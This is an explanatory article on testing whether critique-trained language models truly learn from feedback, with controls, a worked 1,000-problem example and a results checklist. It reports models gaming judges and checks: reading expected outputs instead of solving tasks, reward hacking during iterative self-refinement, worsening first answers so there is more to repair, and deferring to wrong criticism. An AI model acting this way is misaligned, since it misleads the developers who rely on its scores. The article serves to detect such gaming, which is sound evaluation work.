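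A judge's error rate therefore predicts the result of training poorly. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors unlikely to do harm, then tested how well it predicted which of 13 reward models would improve a language model most. The adjusted measure usually did better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Tracking the independent judges' scores across checkpoints gives more direct evidence.

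An error that is harmless at first may not remain so, because the guarantee for rare answers weakens exponentially with the length of training.

### When to use people or executable checks

When a program can settle the question, an executable check is better than another opinion. It can run hidden tests on code, compare a numerical answer with the known solution, or confirm that a quotation appears in the cited source.

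Human review is necessary when judges who see the rubric disagree with those who don't, or when mistakes could cause serious harm, as in medical advice. It is also worthwhile when every judge's score rises but the answers become much longer or more alike, because the judges may share a bias towards those qualities.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the judges' shared mistakes. This set should include answers from late checkpoints, and expert spot checks during training can supply some of the examples. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate less accurate models that make the same mistakes as the judges, and advises checking each combination of model and judge against known answers.

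As a final check, people could compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one from the last checkpoint and one from the checkpoint with the highest independent score, without knowing which is which. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the standard error would be 5 percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to make people prefer one of them in more than 60 pairs. The prompts should be new, because the highest score may be partly due to luck. If the comparison confirms gaming, the developer can return to the better checkpoint and repair the judge or retrain it, which reduced over-optimisation in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

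A model can also cheat on executable checks, for example by finding the expected outputs instead of solving the task. The developer should decide in advance how to count such attempts. According to R&D World, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time. The reported estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

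## Testing whether the model has learned to use feedback

Independent judges can confirm that a revised answer is better than the first one, but their scores don't show why. There are several possible explanations, and each has its own test. The criticism may have helped, the model may have benefited from a second try, or the criticism may have contained the answer. Training may also have made the first answers worse, which leaves more to repair.

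| Possible explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The criticism helped | Replace the real comments with irrelevant ones | Revised answers get worse |
| A second try helped | Ask for a revision without any comment | Revised answers still beat the first ones |
| The comments gave away the answer | Remove the answer from the comments | Much of the gain disappears |
| Training made first answers worse | Compare them with the starting model's first answers | The starting model's are better |

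Several explanations can be true at once, so the developer needs to measure how much each one contributes.

### Choosing fair controls

*Revision or Re-Solving* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) examined how much of the gain from having one language model review another's draft comes from solving the problem again. GPT-5-mini reviewed drafts by the weaker Gemini Flash Lite on science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and accuracy rose from 61.6% for the drafts to 79.3% after review. But GPT-5-mini reached 76.3% without seeing any draft, so most of the 17.7-point gain came from a stronger model answering the questions itself.

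The form of the prompt can also affect accuracy. In programming, Ning and colleagues gave the reviewer an empty program stub instead of a draft, which raised accuracy by 25.9 points for one pair of models and 42.9 for the other, compared with asking the reviewer to solve the problem directly. The reviewer did significantly worse with real drafts from the weaker model than with the stub. A test of criticism therefore needs to compare it with both a plain retry and a comment that has the usual form but no useful content.

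An irrelevant comment should come from a different problem, since a comment on another answer to the same problem may still help. A generic hint is another option. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cuts off wrong solutions partway and has the model continue with no critique, with the real critique or with a generic hint.

Without these controls, it is easy to overestimate how much a comment helped. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the model first predicted three carbon signals for a molecule, then reached the correct number, five, after the user asked it to verify the answer. The request contained no chemistry, so the model must have found the correction by checking its own work.

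Removing the final answer from a comment may not be enough, because the comment can still spell out the calculation. The developer can therefore test two versions of the comment, one without the final answer and one that only marks where the error is.

### A worked example with 1,000 problems

In this invented test, a trained model answers 1,000 problems and gets 600 right. The developer stores these first answers and has the model revise them under five conditions. The middle columns count the four outcomes that ReCrit's reward distinguishes.

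| Condition | Wrong to right | Right kept | Wrong kept | Right to wrong | Revised answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real criticism | 160 | 570 | 240 | 30 | 730 |
| Real criticism, answer removed | 130 | 568 | 270 | 32 | 698 |
| Retry without criticism | 70 | 560 | 330 | 40 | 630 |
| Irrelevant criticism | 60 | 550 | 340 | 50 | 610 |
| Misleading criticism | 30 | 450 | 370 | 150 | 480 |

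Real criticism raises accuracy by 13 points over the first answers. Retrying without criticism raises it by 3 points, so the criticism adds 10. When the developer removes the correct answers from the comments, 6.8 of those 10 points remain, so the other 3.2 depended on seeing the answer.

The model does slightly worse with irrelevant comments than with none, probably because they distract it. Comparing real criticism only with irrelevant criticism would show a gain of 12 points, but 2 of those come from the harm done by the irrelevant comments. Comparing real criticism with a plain retry, which has no comments, gives a more cautious estimate.

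The uncertainty depends on the problems where the two conditions give different results. Suppose 150 problems are right only with real criticism (b) and 50 only with a plain retry (c). With n = 1,000 problems:

- gain = (b − c) / n = 100 / 1,000 = 10 points
- standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = √190 / 1,000 ≈ 1.4 points
- 95% interval ≈ 10 ± 2.7, or 7.3 to 12.7 points

Treating the conditions as two unrelated samples would give a standard error of 2.1 points, so it pays to use the same problems. Ning and colleagues apply McNemar's test, which uses the same two counts:

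(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 99² / 200 ≈ 49

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is very unlikely to explain this result. However, the interval covers only this one trained model, and another training run might produce a different gain.

These results show that the model uses criticism, but it may have used it equally well before training. Suppose the starting model gets 580 first answers right, 590 after a plain retry and 640 after real criticism from the same critic. Criticism therefore added 5 points before training, compared with 10 now. If both estimates have a standard error of about 1.4 points and are independent, the improvement is 5 ± 3.8 points. This is fairly good evidence that the model learned to use criticism better, but the improvement is much less certain than the 10-point gain.

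The number of correct first answers also rose, from 580 to 600, so there is no sign that training made them worse. If the starting model had got 660 right, 6 points of the trained model's 13-point gain would only have made up for a drop in correct first answers.

The two models also make different mistakes, and one model's may be easier to fix. The developer can check this by giving both models the same wrong answers, written by a third model, with the same comments. Shi and colleagues' measure of absorbed hints instead estimates how well a model can do without help.

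### Good criticism that changes nothing

A model may also fail to improve even when the criticism is good. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini wrote detailed feedback using the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. A program masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback.

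As a control, some runs replaced the feedback with "The answer is wrong!". With detailed feedback, Llama-4-Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 maths problems, 26.7 points more than with the control, or eight problems out of 30. On GPQA, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would succeed by its fourth attempt even with the control feedback. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept choosing the same one or two wrong options.

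No model reached its target accuracy, the score it would get if it used all the feedback successfully. On AIME, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below their targets. Jiang and colleagues had another language model, o4-mini, classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still failed after ten attempts. Depending on the task and version, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not using feedback that was clear and accurate. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of o4-mini's classifications.

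Jiang and colleagues call this "feedback resistance", but a model may understand a comment and still be unable to act on it. In a task that applied base-16 rules to multiplication, no model scored above 20%, though the feedback there was also less reliable. The model's confidence in its first answer did not explain the failures. Sampling 25 new answers and discarding those already rejected helped, but the models still fell short of their targets.

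The experiment can't measure the harm criticism does, because models revised only wrong answers. In the 1,000-problem example, it would miss the 30 right answers the model abandoned after real criticism.

A developer can find where useful criticism gets lost by counting how often it changes the answer and how often the change fixes the problem. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for two systems on 4,181 competition problems. In one system, a separate reviewer sent comments to a solver. In the other, three copies of the model discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

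| System | Reviewer's warnings that were right | Answer changed after useful criticism | Problem repaired after useful criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewer | 86.1% | 33.6% | 5.1% |
| Shared discussion | 64.4% | 93.5% | 28.6% |

The separate reviewer was more accurate, but the solver usually ignored its comments. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each comment lowered final accuracy, while placing the comments directly in the solver's working context helped somewhat. The two systems differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it shows that a critic's accuracy is a poor measure of how much it helps.

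The judge can also miss a successful repair. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) inserted errors into good answers. For example, it removed the condition from a database command so that the command deleted every user instead of only inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

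They then selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the error. When a stronger Gemini model judged the two revisions, it preferred the correct one in 80.9% of Qwen's cases but only 54.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The judge could also declare a tie, so not every failure was a preference for the wrong answer. With feedback from real users, the shares were 54% and 34%, but those labels were much less reliable. A developer who already knows the error should therefore have the judge check whether the revision fixes it, as well as compare overall quality.

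### Wrong criticism that changes a right answer

In the 1,000-problem example, the model abandons 150 of its 600 right answers (25%) after misleading criticism, compared with 6.7% on a plain retry. The gap of about 18 points measures how susceptible the model is to false objections. A model that follows every comment can still score very well on a test that uses only good critics.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, used a similar measure with four models and multiple-choice questions in five languages. They considered only questions that a model had answered correctly with a neutral prompt, then told it that some source had chosen a wrong option. Models switched to that option 41.1% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an expert, but 12.5% of the time when it attributed it to a majority. The wrong option and the final instruction were the same, so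 the wording of the claim made a large difference. Accuracy was much higher when the prompt contained only filler text, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. Ravikiran and Vohra caution that a single right answer doesn't prove the model knew the answer.

The test should also control for where the criticism appears. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons often changed several things at once, since a note from the system usually comes before the question and a note from the user after it. The paper therefore moves the same paragraph between positions and changes one phrase at a time. In a training test, misleading comments should appear where the real ones do, in the same tone and at about the same length.

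The developer should report both how often the model accepts right criticism and how often it resists wrong criticism. A model can learn to resist criticism whether it is right or wrong, as Qwen partly did after Abbasloo and Cheng's training. Tayal and colleagues also call for benchmarks with adversarial feedback and for ways to verify where feedback came from.

### New critics, new tasks and equal computation

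A model may learn to respond to one critic's habits. To test this, the developer repeats the comparison between real criticism and a plain retry, using a critic from another model family and tasks absent from training. SCoRe lost its advantage when Abbasloo and Cheng tested it with outside objections.

Generating an answer, a critique and a revision also takes more computation than generating one answer. Xi and colleagues compared their method, Critique-RL, with sampling several answers in parallel and choosing the most common result. They sampled the parallel answers from a model trained directly by reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on MATH with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

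| Texts generated per problem | Parallel answers | Answer, critique and revision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.39% | 58.40% |
| 6 | 55.04% | 59.10% |
| 12 | 56.75% | 65.91% |

Xi and colleagues found that a single sequence of answer, critique and revision did better than a vote among 12 parallel answers. However, they matched the number of texts, not tokens. The critique and revision also need longer prompts, because those prompts include the earlier texts.

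Much of this advantage may come from learning to revise, which a model can do without a critic. In the same study, a model trained with SCoRe reached 56.52% using two answers and no critic, compared with 49.78% for a single answer after direct reinforcement learning. Changing only the critic gives better evidence that the comments matter. With the same answering model, accuracy was 51.84% with a critic trained to imitate examples and 58.40% with the Critique-RL critic. This comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that the comments contained the solution.

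Xi and colleagues also tested their critics on two problem sets they had not used for training. SVAMP contains short arithmetic word problems, and TheoremQA covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Test and model size | No critic | Critic trained by imitation | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, 3B | 70.7 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| SVAMP, 7B | 80.3 | 83.0 | 89.7 |
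| TheoremQA, 3B | 15.1 | 15.3 | 16.8 |
| TheoremQA, 7B | 19.4 | 20.5 | 21.4 |

The paper reports that the larger model improved by 9.4 points on SVAMP and 2.0 on TheoremQA, an average of 5.7. Most of the gain is on SVAMP, which resembles the school maths used in training, so the evidence for transfer to very different tasks is weak.

The same critic also helped some new answering models. With a DeepSeek reasoning model, it raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 21.6% to 30.4%. But the critic trained by imitation raised it to 29.8%, even though only 24.4% of its verdicts were right. A critic that approved every answer would have been right 21.6% of the time. So most of the gain probably came from giving the model a second try.

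Xi and colleagues trained only the critic, so all of these results concern how well the critic transfers. They don't show whether an answering model trained with one critic can learn from another.

### A correct revision is weak evidence

The same problem of cause and effect arises when developers select criticism for training. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, have a weaker model comment on a stronger model's answers. They keep a comment only if it passes two checks:

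keep = (revised answer is correct) × (comment is relevant and useful)

Each term is 1 or 0, so a comment has to pass both checks. The stronger model then learns to write without the comment more like it would with the comment in its prompt. Jin and colleagues add the second check because a vague or irrelevant comment can precede a correct revision without causing it. The original answer may even have been right already, since the first check applies only to the revised one.

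Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers and corrects 30% of them when it retries without comments. Half of the answers receive helpful comments, which raise the correction rate to 60%. The other half receive useless comments, which leave it at 30%. Checking only whether the revised answers are correct keeps 300 helpful comments and 150 useless ones. If the relevance check then passes 90% of those helpful comments and 20% of the useless ones, 270 helpful comments and 30 useless ones remain.

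The double filter reduces the share of useless comments from a third to a tenth, but it doesn't show that any particular comment caused a correction, because half of the corrections made after helpful comments would have happened anyway. To estimate a comment's effect, the developer can generate several revisions with it and several without it, then compare how often the revisions in each set are right.

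Jin and colleagues' own tests show that results can depend a lot on the task. They gave the stronger model 16 chances at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any final answer was right. Where possible, the "harmful" critiques were ones that had already turned a right answer to the same problem into a wrong one.

| Method | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 independent answers | 83.8% | 77.8% |
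| 16 answers, each revised after its own critique | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| 16 answers, each revised after a harmful critique | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On the science questions, harmful critiques removed all the benefit of revising. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, answers revised after harmful critiques still gained about 10 points, so most of the improvement probably came from revising at all. Rereading the instructions may be enough to catch many violations, but the study didn't test retrying without a critique, and the revised answers also used more computation. On 60 competition maths problems, eight revised answers, which required 16 answers from the stronger model, solved 85.0%, compared with 86.7% for 16 independent answers.

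After training with the double filter, a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% without a critic at test time. On science questions, a smaller model improved from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the relevance check added.

### Gaming without training

Scores can become misleading during repeated revision even if the model's parameters never change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, while another instance of GPT-3.5 acted as a judge, scoring each version and suggesting changes. The judge's scores rose well above the human readers' scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

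A copy of the judge that saw only the current essay gave scores close to those of the human readers. The gap between the original judge and the human readers was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Shared history therefore seems to have been a major cause of the gap. GPT-4 showed less of the problem.

Newer systems can still improve a score without improving the result. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this in agents that repeatedly optimise code. The score guiding the agent improved but performance on the real task did not in 73.8% of the experiments with programs for graphics processors and 46.8% of those with other algorithms.

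When testing how a model uses criticism, the developer should hide the conversation from the judge. The developer can still give the judge a description of the known error, which helps it detect when the error has been fixed.

### A checklist for reading the results

The first row describes the full pattern that supports improvement. Any of the others is a reason to doubt it.

| Pattern | Supports | Explanation or next step |
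|---|---|---|
| Real criticism beats a plain retry and irrelevant comments, by more than it did before training. Most of the gain remains without the answers, first answers are no worse, and the model rejects most misleading comments | Improvement | Confirm it with a new critic and new tasks |
| First answers are worse than the starting model's, while revised answers are no better | Gaming | The model has created errors to repair |
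| The training judge's score rises, but a program or a judge that can't see the conversation finds no improvement | Gaming | The revisions appeal to the judge without being better |
| Real criticism, irrelevant criticism and a plain retry give similar results | Neither | The second try explains the gain |
| The gain disappears when the comments no longer contain the answer | Neither, for the answering model | It copies solutions; a critic rewarded for revisions may be gaming its own reward |
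| The model changes its answer as readily after misleading criticism as after good criticism | Neither | It has learned to obey |
| Useful criticism rarely changes the answer, or changes it without fixing the error | Neither | Check whether the model ignores the comments or can't carry them out |
| The gain appears only with the critic used in training | Neither, for general use of feedback | The model may have adapted to that critic |
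| The interval for the change since training began includes zero | Neither | Test more problems and repeat the training run |
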